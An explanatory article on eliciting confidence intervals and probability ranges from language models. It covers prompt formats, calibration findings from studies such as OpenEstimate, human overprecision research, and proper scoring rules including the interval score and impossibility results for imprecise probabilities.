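# Asking Language Models for Confidence Intervals and Probability Ranges

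## What is an interval report, and why ask a model for one?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will usually give a number if a user asks for one, such as an estimate of a population or the probability that a statement is true. An *interval report* is an answer that gives a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Psychologists and statisticians have asked people for such bounds since at least the 1960s. Researchers now ask language models for them too, mostly to learn how much a user should trust an answer.

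Suppose a user asks a model for a 90% interval for the population of Montréal in 2027, and it replies "4.5 to 5.0 million." The user then asks for a lower and an upper probability that Canada will hold a federal election before the end of 2027, and the model replies "0.2 to 0.5." These are different kinds of statement, because the first gives a range for a population and the second gives a range for a probability.

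The population answer is a *quantity interval*, a pair of bounds that should contain an unknown number with a stated probability. Once a statistics office publishes the 2027 figure, anyone can check whether it lies between the bounds. The election answer is a *probability range*, a lower and an upper probability that one statement is true. The election will either take place or not, so no later observation can fall between 0.2 and 0.5. A researcher can therefore count how many of a model's quantity intervals contained the true value, but can't do the same for its probability ranges.

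The widths also mean different things. A wide probability range means that the probabilities themselves are in doubt, but a quantity interval can be wide even when the probabilities are known exactly. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair would give a 90% interval of about 42 to 58 for the number of heads in 100 tosses, but a probability range of 0.5 to 0.5 for heads on the next toss.

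The literature often conflates intervals for quantities with ranges of probabilities, and its terms are inconsistent. For quantities, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses "confidence intervals", *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) uses "credible intervals", and *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses "prediction intervals". A post on the blog Statistical Modeling, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), has "probability ranges" in its title but is about bounds on quantities such as a quarterback's career passing yards. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) uses "probability intervals" to mean ranges of probabilities.

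### Level, coverage and width

The *nominal level* of a quantity interval is the probability with which it should contain the true value, 90% in the Montréal request. The experimenter usually sets it. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) write the level into the prompt and ask for two bounds that fit it. They chose this over asking a model how confident it is because models are trained to follow instructions but generally not to report on their own knowledge.

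Models also produce ranges that nobody requested. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to forecast Montréal's population in 2027, it gave a point forecast of about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. It gave no confidence level for the range. If 700 of a thousand such ranges contained the true value, a reader still could not call them too narrow, because "plausible" does not specify how many should contain it.

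*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a model gives 90% intervals for 100 quantities and 62 of the intervals contain the true value, its coverage is 62%. Coverage describes a set of intervals, because a single interval either contains the true value or doesn't. A single miss doesn't prove the model is at fault, since one in ten 90% intervals should miss.

*Width* is the distance between the two bounds, 440,000 people in GPT-5.1's range. A model could reach perfect coverage by answering "minus infinity to infinity" every time, so coverage alone is a poor guide to quality. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author give a less extreme example: "between 1 million and 1 billion" is certain to contain the population of the United Kingdom but is almost uninformative, while "between 60 and 80 million" is useful but more likely to be wrong. At equal coverage, narrower intervals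 are more informative, so scoring formulas penalize both width and misses.

*Overprecision* means giving intervals that are too narrow, so that their coverage falls below the nominal level. The model whose nominal 90% intervals contained the true value 62 times out of 100 is overprecise. The term comes from psychology. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) defines it as excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs, and treats it as one of three kinds of overconfidence, along with overrating one's own performance and overrating oneself relative to others. A person who is modest about their abilities can still be badly overprecise.

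People tend to give intervals that are too narrow, often far too narrow. Their 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time. In a 1969 study, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa asked people for fractiles, the values below which an unknown quantity should fall with a given probability. The range from the 25% to the 75% fractile should contain the true value half the time, but only about a third of the true values fell inside. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked for high and low estimates on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, and found some intervals only 40% as wide as they needed to be. People who instead chose between two possible answers were much less overconfident, so the task of setting bounds seems to cause part of the problem. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv,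 in a later paper with the same main title, found information technology professionals and students about equally overconfident, although the professionals' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth. Language models have the same problem or a similar one, since none of the 11 that Qin and Andriushchenko tested reached 90% coverage.

### What a single number hides

A range can indicate how uncertain an estimate is, which a single number leaves out. This is the first reason to ask for a range, even though the bounds are so unreliable that a user might prefer a single number.

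A confidence of 50% can come from knowing that a coin is fair, or from knowing nothing, as when someone has to say whether an unfamiliar party will win an election in an unfamiliar country. The first state is *indifference*, where the evidence supports both outcomes equally, and the second is *ignorance*, where there is hardly any evidence. The difference matters as soon as new information arrives. Suppose two people both give 50% for heads before a coin is tossed, and it then lands heads eight times in ten tosses. The person who knows the coin is fair still gives 50% for the next toss. The person who began with no idea of the coin's bias, and treated every bias as equally likely, should now give 75%.

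*First-order uncertainty* is uncertainty about which answer is right. Single probabilities, such as 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, can express it. *Second-order uncertainty* is uncertainty about what those probabilities should be. A single probability leaves this out, but the width of a probability range expresses it. For the fair coin, the range would shrink to a point at 0.5, while for the unfamiliar election it might run from 0.1 to 0.9.

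Yang and colleagues try to get this second kind of uncertainty by asking a model for the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible probability of each candidate answer. Their example is a quiz question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with both England and Wales among the options. (The two hosted it jointly.) Two models might both rate England and Wales as equally likely, one with wide ranges for the two answers and the other with narrow ones. Single numbers would not distinguish the models, but the ranges would indicate ignorance in the first and something close to indifference in the second.

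Their definitions are stricter than the ones above, which apply regardless of where the uncertainty comes from. They reserve "first-order" for uncertainty that the model cannot reduce, such as the ambiguity of a question with several correct answers, and count the rest as second-order. By these definitions, a model with no record of a well-documented date has only second-order uncertainty about it, even if it can assign a definite probability of 0.7 to its best guess.

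A Bayesian represents every state of knowledge by probabilities and updates them on evidence. On this view, no range is needed to represent the difference between the two people with the coin, because they would respond differently to ten tosses. But a user who sees only the 50% cannot detect that difference without either a second number or many further questions.

### How far the answers move

A single number also doesn't show that the model might easily have given a different one. Its answers vary in two ways, which need separate names.

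*Sampling spread* is how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is run repeatedly. Language models generally choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets "70%" on one run may get "65%" on the next. The variation can be small. In a test described in *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts from identical input for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the total variance came from differences between survey responses, and about 4% from differences among repeat runs. The 4% is a share of the total, so it is small partly because the responses themselves varied, but it suggests that one run was a fairly good substitute for three.

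*Prompt-induced spread* is how much a model's answers vary when the same question is put in different words or contexts. "How likely is rain tomorrow?" and "Rate from 0 to 1 your confidence that it will rain tomorrow" should get the same probability, but may not. However, rewording can also change the question. The city of Montréal has less than half the population of its metropolitan area, so a model that gives different populations for the two is behaving correctly.

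A model can give similar answers each time a prompt is rerun and still change its answer when the prompt changes slightly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation by asking models for the probability that a described patient had a given condition. A second version of the prompt added only that the model would be scored on the squared difference between its estimate and the outcome. A forecaster already giving its best estimate has no reason to change it in response. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, answers to the two prompts typically differed by no more than about the variation between reruns of the first prompt. But on diabetes cases, Llama-4 Scout's answers to the first prompt had a standard deviation of only 0.04 across reruns, while the second prompt moved them by 0.25. A user who only reran the first prompt would have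 missed this sensitivity.

How much the wording matters varies from one test to the next. *Look It Up* (2025) reports a fairly mild case, in which two wordings of a request for confidence, put to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions, produced scores with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. However, the correlation would be perfect even if one wording raised every score by ten points. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the changes by giving 11 models ten versions of the instruction to answer, without changing the question. Among answers with the same meaning, stated confidence had an average standard deviation of only about 0.01 on one set of questions and 0.02 on another.

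Using the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, instead of what the model states, does not avoid the problem, because that probability can also change with the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured it for five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed. The mean probability per token (a word or piece of a word) was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a guess and the chance that it was right.

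### The hope and the doubt

A good probability range would fix both omissions. It would be wide where the model had little to go on, so that a reader could tell ignorance from indifference. It would also show how much the answer depends on wording. If a model's single number drifts between 0.35 and 0.6 as the wording changes, a range of 0.35 to 0.6 would show that in one reply, without dozens of paraphrases. An interval for a quantity could do the same for an estimate that shifts from prompt to prompt.

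Intervals are open to doubt because the model writes the two bounds the same way it writes a single number, as text in response to a prompt, so whatever changes the number may also change the bounds. Suppose one wording yields "0.3 to 0.5" and a paraphrase yields "0.6 to 0.8". Each range is fairly narrow, which suggests that the model is fairly sure of the probability, yet the two do not overlap. A reader who saw only one of them would be worse off than with a single number, because the range would give false assurance. Yamin and colleagues raise the underlying worry about single probabilities, that a stated belief might be just more text, unconnected to anything else the model outputs or decides. Asking for two numbers does not by itself remove that worry.

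The width of a range can be stable and still carry no information, as it would if a model always put its bounds 0.1 either side of its best guess. Xia and colleagues make a similar point about single confidences with a simulated estimator that outputs 0.5 for every answer. It scores perfectly on stability and zero on sensitivity to what the answer is. A useful range must stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes, and widen on questions where the model has less information or its answers vary more.

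## What forms can the request take, and does the form matter?

A researcher who wants a 90% interval can ask a model for the two bounds, or ask for a fuller description and calculate the bounds from it. Recent tests use four formats, which ask for two bounds, for two bounds and a median, for five percentiles, or for a named probability distribution with its parameters. (Probability ranges need different prompts, and some methods skip the request and compute an interval from token probabilities.)

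A prompt in *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions for this kind of estimation, includes a sample estimate of the average annual revenue of small businesses in some region. The estimate is a lognormal distribution with a mean of $250,000 and a standard deviation of $150,000. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the normal bell curve, suits amounts of money that cannot fall below zero but could turn out far higher than expected. Suppose a model expressed exactly this distribution in each of the four formats.

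### Four requests for one interval

The simplest request names a confidence level and asks for a lower and an upper bound. Epstein and colleagues tell the model that it is a careful quantitative estimator, then ask for an interval at a given percentage in the form 10^L to 10^U. For the revenue question, a 90% answer would be L = 4.94 and U = 5.73, or roughly $87,000 to $537,000. Powers of ten suit questions where the answer could be in the hundreds or the billions, but a small change in an exponent can change the bound a lot. Lowering U by 0.1 in this example takes about $110,000 off the upper bound.

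A prompt that asks for a 90% interval needs no conversion. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* asks for a point estimate with a 95% interval, and converting that to 90% requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the distribution is normal, each side of the interval shrinks by about 16%. The lognormal example has a 95% interval of $72,000 to $636,000, and its correct 90% interval is $86,000 to $534,000. Shrinking the 95% interval as if the distribution were normal would instead give $118,000 to $590,000.

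Adding a median shows where the model's central estimate lies between the bounds. Qin and Andriushchenko's prompt calls the model a calibrated forecasting assistant and gives it a question, some background and a tool for searching news articles. The model has to mark each article as relevant or not, and to rely on prior knowledge "with wide intervals" if it finds nothing relevant. It then gives a lower bound, a median and an upper bound at a stated confidence level. Stating the level matters because models give narrower ranges when the prompt omits it. For the revenue question, the answer would be $86,000, $214,000 and $534,000. The median is far below the midpoint of the bounds, $310,000, so the interval allows for a larger error upwards than downwards, which the two bounds alone would not show. When Qin and Andriushchenko compared width with error, they used the midpoint as the point estimate,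 which can misstate the error of a lopsided interval.

Asking for five percentiles shows more of the distribution's shape than asking for fewer. The percentile prompt in *OpenEstimate* tells the model to act as a statistical expert and give the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. It explains the 5th percentile as a value with "only a 5% chance" of the truth being below it. The prompt also asks the model to list known facts, possible data sources, biases and edge cases before it answers. The 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% interval, and the 25th and 75th bound a 50% interval, so each reply gives a researcher intervals at two confidence levels to check.

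The richest format asks for a whole distribution. For a normal distribution, Renda and colleagues ask the model for its best estimate of an average and a standard deviation that reflects uncertainty about that average. The model must propose at least three candidate pairs, compute the 68% and 95% intervals each implies, and then choose one. The prompt repeats several times that the standard deviation should not describe how individuals differ. The two are easy to confuse, but small businesses, for example, may have revenues anywhere from almost nothing to millions of dollars even if their average is known precisely.

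| Request | Reply (thousands of dollars) | Conversion | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bounds at 90% | 86, 534 | none | 86 to 534 |
| Lower, median, upper at 90% | 86, 214, 534 | drop the median | 86 to 534 |
| Five percentiles | 86, 147, 214, 312, 534 | take the 5th and 95th | 86 to 534 |
| Lognormal distribution | mean 250, standard deviation 150 | compute on the log scale | 86 to 534 |
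| Normal distribution | mean 250, standard deviation 150 | mean ± 1.645 standard deviations | 3 to 497 |

The last two rows have the same mean and standard deviation but quite different intervals, so the choice of distribution is part of the answer. For proportions, models usually choose a third distribution, the beta, which lies between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The sample answer in the beta prompt, α = 5 and β = 15, means a proportion of about 0.25 with a 90% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.42, although few readers could tell this from the parameters.

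### Where the conversion can go wrong

The lognormal is the easiest of these distributions to misread, because people describe it in two ways. One gives the mean and standard deviation in ordinary units, as the revenue example does. The other gives μ and σ, the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, which is what statisticians usually write. To get from the first description to an interval, a program has to pass through the second (with amounts in thousands of dollars):

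- σ² = ln(1 + 150²/250²) = ln 1.36 ≈ 0.307, so σ ≈ 0.555
- μ = ln 250 − σ²/2 ≈ 5.368
- bounds = exp(μ ± 1.645σ) ≈ 86 and 534

If the model replies on the log scale, with 5.37 and 0.55, and the program reads those numbers as ordinary units, the interval becomes $4,500 to $6,300. If the program instead treats 250 as a logarithm, the median has more than a hundred digits. The second error is obvious, but the first produces plausible amounts of money. A mixed reply is even harder to catch. A mean of 250 in ordinary units with a standard deviation of 0.55 from the log scale gives $249,100 to $250,900, which a researcher who missed the error would count as overprecision by the model.

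Units can also cause errors. The *OpenEstimate* prompt tells models to write 3.5 million dollars as 3.5, not 3,500,000, when the unit is millions. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the study, made unit errors so large that its average error was orders of magnitude above the others'. The prompt for a mean and a spread is also ambiguous, because it asks for "standard deviation or variance" but has a field only for the standard deviation, so a model that entered the variance there would give the square of the right number.

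Some researchers have stopped asking models for the spread. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method, takes only a central estimate from the model and sets the standard deviation by a fixed rule based on the kind of evidence. This makes the width easy to audit but discards anything the model could have conveyed about its own uncertainty. Where past data supply a starting distribution, *LEAP* also rejects any central estimate more than four standard deviations from that distribution's mean, on the grounds that it probably reflects a unit mismatch, an outdated memory or a confusion between two assets.

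### What OpenEstimate found

Renda and colleagues wanted quantities that they could check but that a model was unlikely to have memorized. They computed averages for random subgroups in three datasets, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. This gave 178 statistics: 43 on salaries from the jobs site Glassdoor, 61 on company finance from PitchBook, and 74 on health from NHANES, a US government survey. Most involve one to three conditions, and each condition had to change the average by at least 5%. A model could estimate these averages from general knowledge about diabetes or startups.

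The six models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two sizes of Llama, all well behind today's best, and each replied with a distribution. For comparison, Renda and colleagues made estimates from only five records, such as patients or job postings, drawn at random from the relevant subgroup. A model that is no more accurate than these estimates adds little to what a quick look at the data would provide.

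On that test, o4-mini did well on health and poorly on salaries. Its central estimate was closer to the truth than the five-record estimate for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. Against the 30-record estimate, the shares fell to 38% for health and 9% for salaries but stayed at 51% for finance. A few very large companies probably dominate the finance averages, so even 30 records give a poor estimate.

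These shares cover only the central estimates. To judge the whole distribution, Renda and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the true value and penalizes both misplaced and needlessly wide predictions. They divided each model's score by the score from five records, so a ratio above 1 means the model did worse than the five records.

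| Model | Company finance | Health | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.74 | 19.17 | 10.56 |

Only one of the 18 ratios is below 1, and only slightly. In the health results, o4-mini's estimates were usually closer to the truth than those from five records, but its distributions scored worse. Both can be true if the misses are large or the stated uncertainty is wrong.

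The models' distributions were still useful when combined with data. When Renda and colleagues updated o4-mini's distribution with five records, the result was closer to the truth than an estimate from the five records alone in about 70% of cases in every domain. For health, this advantage had disappeared by 30 records.

For health statistics, the width of a model's distribution was a good guide to which of its estimates were accurate, but this was not reliably true for salaries or finance. On salaries, the models' distributions were about as wide as the five records would justify, but their estimates were less accurate than the five-record estimate. On finance, the models were both more confident and less accurate than the five-record estimate. Even for the best models, a range had to extend three standard deviations either side of the mean to include 80% of the true finance values, compared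 with about 1.3 for a normal distribution. On health, some models gave distributions that were too narrow and others gave ones that were too wide. Users therefore can't rely on a model's record on health questions to interpret its ranges for startup funding.

Renda and colleagues then varied the settings for GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model, which has extra training to work through a problem before it answers. They changed the temperature or reasoning effort, the system prompt, and the format, asking for a distribution directly, for five percentiles, or for a mean and a spread. None of these changes made the central estimates much more or less accurate. Temperature and system prompt also had negligible effects on calibration, or how well the stated uncertainty matched the errors.

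The format affected calibration. The direct request worked best for o4-mini and the percentile request worked best for GPT-4o. For each model, the best format was the one that produced the widest distributions. Since the models tended to be overconfident, almost anything that widened their answers would have helped, so this doesn't show that asking for percentiles or parameters is a better way to elicit the information a model has. The prompts also differ in more than format. Only the direct request makes the model compare three candidate distributions and compute their intervals first, which may explain some of the difference.

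### Format effects in people

Format makes a larger difference in some studies of people. Soll and Klayman compared asking for one 80% interval with asking separately for a low number that the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding and a high number that it had a 90% chance of falling below. The two formats are logically equivalent, since a 10% chance of missing on each side leaves 80% in the middle, but people were modestly less overconfident when they set the bounds separately.

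In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the full range of possible answers into bins and had people give each bin a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. In the first experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents predicted the city's high temperature a month ahead in three formats. The 90% intervals they gave directly contained the true temperature 74% of the time, as did the intervals formed from separate 5% and 95% bounds. The 90% intervals calculated from the bins contained it 88% of the time.

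The gain did not come from better guesses, because the midpoints of the intervals were no closer to the truth. Width alone does not explain the gain either. The intervals from the bins averaged 32°F wide and the ordinary ones 24°F, but the intervals from separate bounds averaged 33°F and did no better than the ordinary ones. A few people had given extreme bounds, which raised the average width without improving anyone else's coverage.

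In a second experiment, this time on temperatures in Washington, DC, Haran and colleagues found coverage of 74% with bins and only 29% with ordinary 90% intervals. The advantage held whether the bins together spanned 100 or 200 degrees and whether there were ten or twenty of them. However, the true temperatures within each experiment were close together, between 67°F and 73°F in the first and between 31°F and 40°F in the second, so an unusually cold or warm week could have changed the coverage of every format at once. The comparison between formats is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

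Bin probabilities also need a rule for converting them into an interval. Haran and colleagues start from the most probable bin, add whole neighbouring bins until another would take the total above 90%, and then add enough of the next bin to reach 90%. Suppose the revenue distribution puts 8% below $100,000, 37% between $100,000 and $200,000, and 28%, 14% and 7% in the next three bins of the same size, with 6% above $500,000. The rule gives an interval from zero to about $443,000, whereas the percentiles of the same distribution gave $86,000 to $534,000. Both intervals contain 90% of the probability, but the first covers the most probable bins and the second leaves out 5% at each end. A researcher who compares formats without allowing for this could attribute a difference caused by the conversion rule to the model's judgment.

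Asking people to judge an interval instead of producing one has an even more striking effect. Winman, Hansson and Juslin found in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) that overconfidence almost vanished when people estimated the probability that an interval contained the quantity. In a study by Teigen and Jørgensen, described in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, participants gave 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain, then estimated that their own intervals had around a 50% chance of being right.

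Winman and colleagues turned this into a procedure. A person sees an interval and states the probability that it contains the answer. If that probability is above the target, the next interval is narrower, and if it is below, the next is wider, until the stated probability matches the target. The resulting intervals were less overprecise, but the benefit disappeared when people went back to setting bounds themselves. Haran and colleagues report that the benefit of their bins did carry over, because people who had used them went on to consider a broader range of values when setting ordinary intervals.

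One explanation for the gap between producing and judging intervals is that people reason from a small sample in memory. Winman and colleagues call this naive sampling: people process the sample without bias but assume that it looks like the whole population. If someone recalls five comparable values at random and uses the smallest and largest as bounds, a sixth value will fall between them only two-thirds of the time, because any of the six is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. The bounds are therefore overconfident. But if someone else supplies the interval, the share of the same five values inside it is, on average, the correct probability.

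### Later format tests on models

Two later studies compared formats on a mix of older and newer models, mostly for single probabilities rather than quantities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked models for the probability that a statement about a described scene was true, before and after they read one new sentence. One format asked for a single probability. The other asked for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, which a program then averaged. The five-estimate format made extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) less common in all 15 model setups, by 7 to 39 percentage points. However, it also made most models respond less to the new sentence, by up to 14 points. Asking for several estimates can therefore pull a model's answers towards the middle whether or not the evidence justifies it.

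Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether asking for five estimates also brings answers closer to a correct value. In one example, a model asked for a single estimate gave a 2% probability that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5% that averaged 1.9%, almost the same as its single estimate. Only 11 of the 45 planned comparisons in the main experiments showed an effect in the predicted direction, and just one of those effects was clearly large enough to matter by the standard set in advance.

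A follow-up experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Asking for weights as well as five estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed the same measures by less than 0.1 points. The increase in error came from the longer request, which led the model to write different estimates.

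Neither these tests nor *OpenEstimate* gave a model a set of bins or asked it to judge a ready-made interval, the formats with the largest reported benefits for people. The naive-sampling account depends on how people draw a few examples from memory, so it gives no strong reason to expect the same benefit in models. Researchers could easily test this on quantities like those in *OpenEstimate*, provided that they varied only the format of the prompts and used one rule to convert every reply into an interval.

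## How is an interval report scored?

To compare formats or models fairly, a researcher needs a score that improves only when the intervals do. Coverage isn't such a score, because infinitely wide intervals maximize it. Requiring coverage of exactly 90% doesn't fix this, because a model that knew nothing could reach about 90% by answering "minus infinity to infinity" to nine questions in ten and "0 to 0" to the tenth.

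### The interval score

The usual solution for quantity intervals is the *interval score*, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the truth. Lower scores are better. Researchers often name it after Robert Winkler, who published it in 1972, although *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) also credits a 1968 paper by Dunsmore. The formula is:

- interval score = width + (2/α) × the distance by which the truth lies outside the interval

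Here α is one minus the nominal level, so it is 0.1 for a 90% interval and 0.01 for a 99% interval.

Suppose a model gives the interval 5 to 7 and the truth is 9. The width is 2, and the interval misses by 2. At the 90% level the score is 2 + 20 × 2 = 42. At the 99% level it is 2 + 200 × 2 = 402, because a 99% interval should miss far less often.

| Interval | Truth | Score at 90% | Score at 99% |
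|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 to 7 | 7.1 | 4 | 22 |
| 5 to 7 | 9 | 42 | 402 |
| 4 to 10 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Truths of 7.1 and 9 count equally as misses when measuring coverage, but the interval score penalizes the more distant miss more heavily. A model can therefore have lower coverage than another and still score better, as GPT-5.1 did against GPT-5.4 in Qin and Andriushchenko's test. Scores at different nominal levels are not comparable. In Epstein and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini, the average score rose from about 28 at the 90% level to 238 at the 99% level, mostly because the penalty multiplier is ten times as large at 99%.

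### Why honest bounds give the best score

The multiplier 2/α looks arbitrary, but it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster has a probability distribution for the unknown number and is considering whether to raise the upper bound by a small amount δ. The interval becomes wider by δ whatever happens. If the truth lies above the bound, the miss also shrinks by δ, which saves (2/α) × δ. On average, then:

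- cost of raising the bound = δ
- saving from raising the bound = (2/α) × δ × P(truth is above the bound)
- the two are equal when P(truth is above the bound) = α/2

Raising the upper bound improves the expected score as long as more than α/2 of the forecaster's probability lies above it, and lowering it improves the score when less than α/2 does. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so at the 90% level the best report leaves 5% of the forecaster's probability beyond each bound. If an overprecise forecaster left 20% above the upper bound, each point of extra width there would reduce the expected penalty by about four points.

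A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, and *strictly proper* if any other report gives a worse expected score.

This result applies only to intervals with equal tails. A prompt that asks for "a 90% interval" doesn't specify equal tails, and many different intervals contain 90% of a distribution's probability. A model might reasonably give the shortest one, but *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proved that no score can make the shortest interval the best report across the kinds of distribution that matter in practice.

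In the small-business revenue example, the equal-tailed interval of $86,000 to $534,000 has an expected score of about 620, in thousands of dollars, compared with about 725 for the interval built from the most probable bins, zero to $443,000. A model that gave the second interval would look worse even though both intervals come from the same distribution. Asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles avoids this problem.

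### Quantities of very different size

The interval score is in the same units as the quantity, so large quantities dominate an average across questions. At the 90% level, an interval that misses a city's population by 100,000 people adds two million to the score as a penalty, while one that misses an inflation rate by two percentage points adds 40.

Qin and Andriushchenko address this by taking the logarithm of both bounds and of the true value before applying the formula, then averaging the results to get the *mean log interval score*. With natural logarithms, the interval 5 to 7 scores ln(7/5) + 20 × ln(9/7), or about 5.4, when the true value is 9. The interval 5 million to 7 million gets the same score when the true value is 9 million, because the score depends only on the ratios between the values.

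Logarithms keep numbers in the same order, so an upper bound with 5% of the probability above it still has 5% above it on the log scale, and the argument for honest bounds still holds. Brehmer and Gneiting describe a family of proper scores that measure distance on different increasing scales. Winkler's original score is essentially the only one in the family that treats high and low misses alike and stays the same when every number shifts by the same amount. The log version changes under such shifts, but it makes quantities of different sizes comparable. It also can't handle negative numbers, and a lower bound of zero makes the width infinite.

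Epstein and colleagues' models answered in powers of ten, so the scores are already on a log scale and need no conversion. On that scale, a 90% interval that misses the true value by one power of ten receives a 20-point penalty.

Researchers can score a full distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each possible value, the CRPS takes the forecast probability that the quantity is at or below that value, subtracts 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares across all values. The result is equivalent to a weighted combination of interval scores at every nominal level.

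### Why the same method fails for probability ranges

A researcher could apply the interval score to a probability range, such as 0.4 to 0.7 for rain tomorrow, by counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, even though a single outcome can't refute such a range. At the 90% level, that range would score 6.3 if it rained and 8.3 if it didn't, while the range 0 to 1 would score 1 either way. Anyone whose probability of rain was between 5% and 95% would get the best expected score by reporting 0 to 1.

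Many events together test interval reports better than a single event does. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proposes that the number of events that happen should lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A model that gives 0.4 to 0.7 for each of 100 events passes if between 40 and 70 of them happen. An insurer that pays $1,000 for each event could use these intervals to plan for total claims of $40,000 to $70,000.

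However, as Höltgen points out, a forecaster who always answers 0 to 1 passes every time. A model can also pass despite large errors if they cancel out. Suppose it gives 0.8 to 0.9 for 50 events, none of which happen, and 0.1 to 0.2 for another 50, all of which happen. The lower bounds add up to 45 and the upper bounds to 55, and 50 events happened, so the model passes.

### The impossibility result

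The *Brier score* works well for single probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. The Brier score is strictly proper, so it is natural to try extending it to ranges.

One option is to average the penalties for the two ends of the range. For 0.4 to 0.7, the average is 0.225 if the event happens and 0.325 if it doesn't. The single probability 0.55 gets lower penalties, 0.2025 and 0.3025, so nobody would have a reason to report the range. Another option is to count only the end closer to the outcome. The range 0 to 1 would then always get a perfect score of zero, which removes any reason to report something else.

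Changing the formula can't fix this if the score must be a single number that changes only slightly when the report changes slightly. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) set out to generalize the Brier score to lower and upper probabilities in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*. In the 2012 journal version, they proved that no continuous, real-valued score for such ranges is strictly proper.

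Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, gives a short argument for a closely related result. It applies to any range for a single event, such as 0.4 to 0.7 for heads:

1. Suppose the coin lands heads. As a single probability for heads moves from 0 to 1, its penalty moves continuously from the worst possible to the best possible. Whatever penalty the range gets, some single probability *p* therefore gets exactly the same one.
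2. Now suppose the coin lands tails. If the range had a smaller penalty than *p*, it would never do worse than *p* and would sometimes do better. Nobody would have a reason to report *p*, not even someone who knew that the probability was exactly *p*.
3. If the range had a larger penalty than *p* on tails, nobody would have a reason to report the range, not even someone whose evidence supported it.
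4. A score that avoids both results must give *p* and the range the same penalty on tails as well as on heads.

For any probability range, there is a single probability that scores at least as well whatever the outcome. An honest range can therefore tie for the best score, but no scoring rule can make it the only best report.

Suppose someone knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Some philosophers, notably James Joyce, hold that this evidence requires a belief that covers the whole range, and that settling on 0.5 would be irrational. Schoenfield's argument against this view implies that the requirement can't come from the pursuit of accuracy.

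Schoenfield has a second argument, for ranges centred on 0.5, that doesn't score accuracy with numbers. It therefore still applies if a defender of ranges objects that the accuracy of an imprecise belief should not be a precise number either. The range 0.05 to 0.95 for heads implies the same range for tails, so it must be equally accurate whichever way the coin lands, and the same is true of 0.5. If either were more accurate than the other on heads, it would also be more accurate on tails, and the other would be a bad report in every case. So neither can be more accurate than the other. The argument assumes that accuracy depends only on the stated probabilities and the outcome. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* reports that only some measures of accuracy, combined with only some decision rules, recommend imprecision.

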